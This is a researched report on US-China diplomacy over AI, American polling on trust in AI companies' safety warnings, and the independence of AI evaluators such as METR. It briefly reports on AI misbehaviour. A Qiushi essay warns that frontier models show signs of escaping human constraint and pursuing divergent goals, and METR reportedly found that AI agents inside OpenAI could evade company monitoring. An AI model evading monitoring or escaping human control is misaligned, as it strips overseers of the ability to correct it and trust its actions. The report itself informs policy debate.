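China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan subtitled *Winning the Race*, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. The plan came before Li's proposal, and Kratsios was speaking about international bodies in general, so both show a standing American suspicion rather than a considered response to the Chinese organization.

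The organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, presents it as China's response to appeals from developing countries. At a UN meeting in Geneva that July, the Chinese envoy Jia Guide likewise stressed sharing AI's benefits and closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

China would gain from much of what it proposes. It opposes export controls because it is short of advanced chips, and its companies give away models that developing countries could adopt. An organization based in Shanghai would also give China more say over standards. American officials can therefore accuse Beijing of self-interest with about as much justification as Global Times had in accusing Amodei.

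The proposals would benefit China, but they could also help the many poorer countries that lack computing power and data in their own languages. They would not have required anyone to train fewer or weaker models, so we can't infer from Washington's cool response how it would answer a Chinese offer to pause.

### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments held talks despite the angry replies to Amodei. By 24 September they had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit later that week, they announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The talks weren't a response to Amodei, since the commerce ministry had already said on 9 September that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue.

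ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline and quoted both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had renamed it, so the name doesn't mean that the governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, but the quoted passages didn't define an incident or require anyone to report one. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the Chinese statement as light on details.

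Setting up such a channel costs almost nothing and doesn't slow anyone's research. A government that wanted to race would agree to it as readily as one that wanted to pause, because both would want to prevent an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles afterward. The AI agreement is therefore very weak evidence that Washington or Beijing would accept a slowdown, though it may be useful in an emergency.

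A government would risk more by using the channel than by agreeing to it. Reporting an accident would reveal a weakness and perhaps something about its most advanced systems, so an honest report would be a better signal of good faith than the agreement itself. Calls might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

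The governments' public tone softened. On 28 September, two weeks after Guo had complained of fear-mongering, Anadolu Agency reported that Beijing saw dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the next day Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail. Until both governments publish the same commitments, Trump's description binds neither government and is weak evidence of what they agreed. It also gave him an answer to critics at home who said he was ignoring the danger.

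### The Qiushi essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published the essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan). The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

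The warning is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese leaders regard talk of extinction as an American trick. It echoed a central claim of the American companies that Global Times had accused of fear-mongering two months earlier. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece on the journal's website, repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, so the editors probably didn't consider it a mistake.

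*Qiushi* explains party policy to officials at home, which is a reason to take the passage seriously. A government trying only to frighten Americans into slowing down would have little reason to alarm its own officials too. Alarming them also has a small political drawback, because they can now cite the party's journal when they argue for restraining a Chinese company. But the date suggests that the editors may also have been thinking of the Shenzhen meeting, and perhaps wanted to prepare party members for an agreement with Trump.

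The essay shares a weakness with Amodei's, since both describe a danger to everyone and then recommend arrangements that suit their own side. It blames unnamed countries for unilateral export controls and for forming small clubs outside the UN, and it praises the new organization in Shanghai. An American reader could judge the danger by the policy attached to it and dismiss the warning as a way to get chip controls lifted, just as Global Times dismissed Amodei's as a way to keep them.

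It also doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it for the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese press has printed such calls when they came from elsewhere. In October, 张 (2026) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI governance specialist attending a forum in China, for *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. Miailhe said that the world had to slow the AI race and that China and the United States would have to agree on what not to do, because no country had much reason to slow down while another refused to be bound. Unlike Amodei, he asked the same of both countries and didn't want either to stay ahead. He also praised China's latest AI safety framework, which may have made the interview easier to publish.

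Beijing could give the warning more weight by ordering Chinese companies to stop. One of them, Zhipu, has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. That is close to the process that *Qiushi* warned about, and China would give something up by limiting it, whether or not the United States did the same.

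## Surveys and interviews: what the accusations do to trust in safety warnings

An accusation of self-interest might reduce trust in the person giving a warning without changing what people think about AI or what they want the government to do. Pollsters have measured all three attitudes in the United States, though usually in separate surveys.

### Trust in the companies

Most Americans doubted AI companies' motives months before the disputes of September 2026. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May and asked whether AI companies were encouraging AI use for each of four purposes. Of those polled, 78 percent said yes to "give themselves more power", 78 percent to replacing human workers, 71 percent to making scientific and medical advances and 68 percent to making tasks easier. At least 49 percent must have said yes to both power and scientific advances, so many people think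 the companies have both selfish and public-spirited motives.

That question was about promoting AI, not warning about it. Someone who thinks a company wants power could see its warnings as a sales pitch or as a reluctant admission.

*National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 70 percent distrusted AI developers to "adequately prioritize safety" and 12 percent trusted them. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup found 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. YouGov reported that when an AI interviewer let Americans talk freely, 32 percent brought up corporate responsibility, a topic that included profit motives.

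A company can improve its reputation by giving something up. In the spring of 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* asked people open-ended questions, and supporters of both parties praised Anthropic for its costly refusal of government demands. This fits the theory of costly signals, although people who praise a company for defying the government may not believe its warnings about AI.

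### Belief in the danger and support for slowing down

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that trust in businesses' use of AI declined while the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. If distrust of companies made people dismiss the danger, we would expect concern to have fallen too. But "harm" includes lost jobs, so the figures don't measure belief in catastrophe.

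Concern also remained high just after David Sacks accused the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture that September. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The accusations didn't end public concern, though it might have risen further without them.

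Polls from before and after the dispute don't settle whether the accusations affect trust in safety warnings. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the result as 64 percent, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

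Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75 percent in Pew's February poll and 65 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. The share among all respondents looks unchanged because 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. Either the dispute changed some minds, or unsure people chose "about right" because they had no other way to avoid taking a side.

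Republicans may have become less worried about the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In the September AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. We would expect this if Republicans had listened to Sacks, but they may instead have listened to President Trump's argument that a slowdown would help China, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

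The AP-NORC poll also found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults overall called this extremely or very important, compared with slightly under half for competing with China. If the September arguments did influence Republicans, they seem to have weakened support for slowing AI down more than the wish to keep it under human control.

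Support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the CBS poll a year later, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Just Capital (2026) asked in August what problems a pause would cause. Among people who opposed a pause, 55 percent said losing technological and military dominance would be a major problem, and 54 percent said the same of Chinese competition. The survey's list of five possible problems didn't include helping the leading companies keep their lead, so the results don't show how many opponents share Sacks's suspicion.

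### Whether distrust makes people want regulation

People who don't trust companies to police themselves have a good reason to want the government to do it, and both attitudes are common. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76 percent of adults thought businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI. It also found that 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025.

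*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that, in a 2023 national survey, support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among those who trusted the government more. This is the best evidence that accusing companies of greed could increase support for regulation, but it is only a correlation. Fear of AI may lead people both to distrust the companies building it and to want restrictions.

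*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, found that trust in the organizations developing and managing AI did not predict whether people supported developing it.

Even if distrust causes support for regulation, a poll could easily miss the effect of an accusation. Suppose 80 percent of people who distrust AI companies want new rules, compared with 60 percent of those who trust them. If an accusation moves 10 percent of the public from trust to distrust, and these people adopt the views of the group they join, support for new rules rises by only 2 points, which is within the AP-NORC poll's margin of error.

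The charge of regulatory capture might have the opposite effect to a simple charge of greed, because it implies that the rules themselves would serve the companies. It should be most persuasive to people who also distrust the government, as many do. In the May CBS poll, 67 percent said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate uses of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported an early 2026 poll in which 63 percent of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

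Many of the same voters still want caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 favored careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries like China, but voters agreed much less on who should regulate it. An accuser may therefore find it easier to turn people against a particular regulator or bill than against regulation in general.

### An experiment that could test the accusation

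Researchers don't appear to have run an experiment on how an accusation of commercial motive changes people's reactions to an AI warning. The classic experiments on speakers and their interests were about peace plans and court powers, and people may react differently to a technology company.

A suitable experiment would show people the same warning and vary at random whether it came from a company, an academic, a government official or a former employee. Half the people in each group would also read that the speaker stood to profit. Researchers would then ask, in separate questions, whether the danger was real, the speaker was honest and the government should act.

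To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in belief in the warning from 50 to 45 percent, the researchers would need about 1,600 people who read the accusation and 1,600 who didn't. To find out whether the accusation reduced belief in a company's warning by 5 points more than it reduced belief in an academic's, they would need about 12,500 people in total, far more than the 2,000 in a typical poll.

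### What policy experts said about company influence

Experts on AI policy had a different idea of regulatory capture from the one in Sacks's accusations. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports the channels of influence that experts named most often in 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with European and British policy specialists. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

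| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
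| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would use this influence to get weak regulation or none. They described companies setting the agenda by, for example, telling policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, which is central to Sacks's charge. One of the three said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialized their products, a reason that no longer applies to Anthropic or OpenAI.

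Some interviewees saw self-interest in companies' support for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Another interviewee thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company can't have captured a regulator that doesn't exist yet. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured. The researchers also questioned the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture, which suited those companies' interests.

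The counts show which channels came to experts' minds, not how much each one changed policy. The interviewer also gave the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. But a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also found companies arguing mainly for less regulation. It mapped the industry's influence on AI law and oversight, and the dominant argument it found was that "regulation stifles innovation", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

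### How distrust spreads to evaluators

Ten of the 17 interviews mentioned industry influence on academics, and critics raised a similar worry about AI evaluators in September 2026. Olson reported that many safety organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free in their analysis, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Skeptics said competitors would not accept METR as an inspector because of its ties to Anthropic.

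In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it worked in a shared research center that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

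On X, Bass (2026) made a harsher, unverified allegation that the evaluator METR depended on funders whose wealth came largely from Anthropic shares. Bass concluded that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. That doesn't follow even if the allegation is true, though a funder's shares could still give METR a reason to avoid damaging Anthropic.

Doubts about independence can greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. In the earlier example of a neutral but fallible adviser, a warning raised the probability of severe danger from 10 to 31 percent. If the adviser is an evaluator confirming a company's warning, and officials think there is an even chance that it merely repeats the company's claims, the probability rises to only 14 percent. But if the evaluator contradicts the company, these doubts make no difference, because an evaluator that merely repeated the company's claims would not contradict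 it.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and said that monitoring looked weaker in examples withheld from the public than in the public evidence. Two days later, METR reported that AI agents inside OpenAI could avoid the company's monitoring in several ways.

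These criticisms are good evidence against the charge that METR goes easy on Anthropic. They don't weaken Bass's other charge, that METR and its funders benefit from alarm about AI, because an evaluator that wanted to spread alarm would also criticize safeguards. METR's judgment that the risk was probably low is better evidence against that charge.

Anthropic also keeps some control over what METR publishes. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions don't address an evaluator's friendships or hope of being invited back.

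The evaluators' own rules have gaps too. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations. That November, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the members' overlapping staff and funders in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman added that the forum's independence standard overlooked recent employment at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers, and let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

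In a 2025 poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72 percent of adults said independent experts should test AI products for safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would remove the direct payment, but an evaluator would still need people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked at the AI companies or have friends there.
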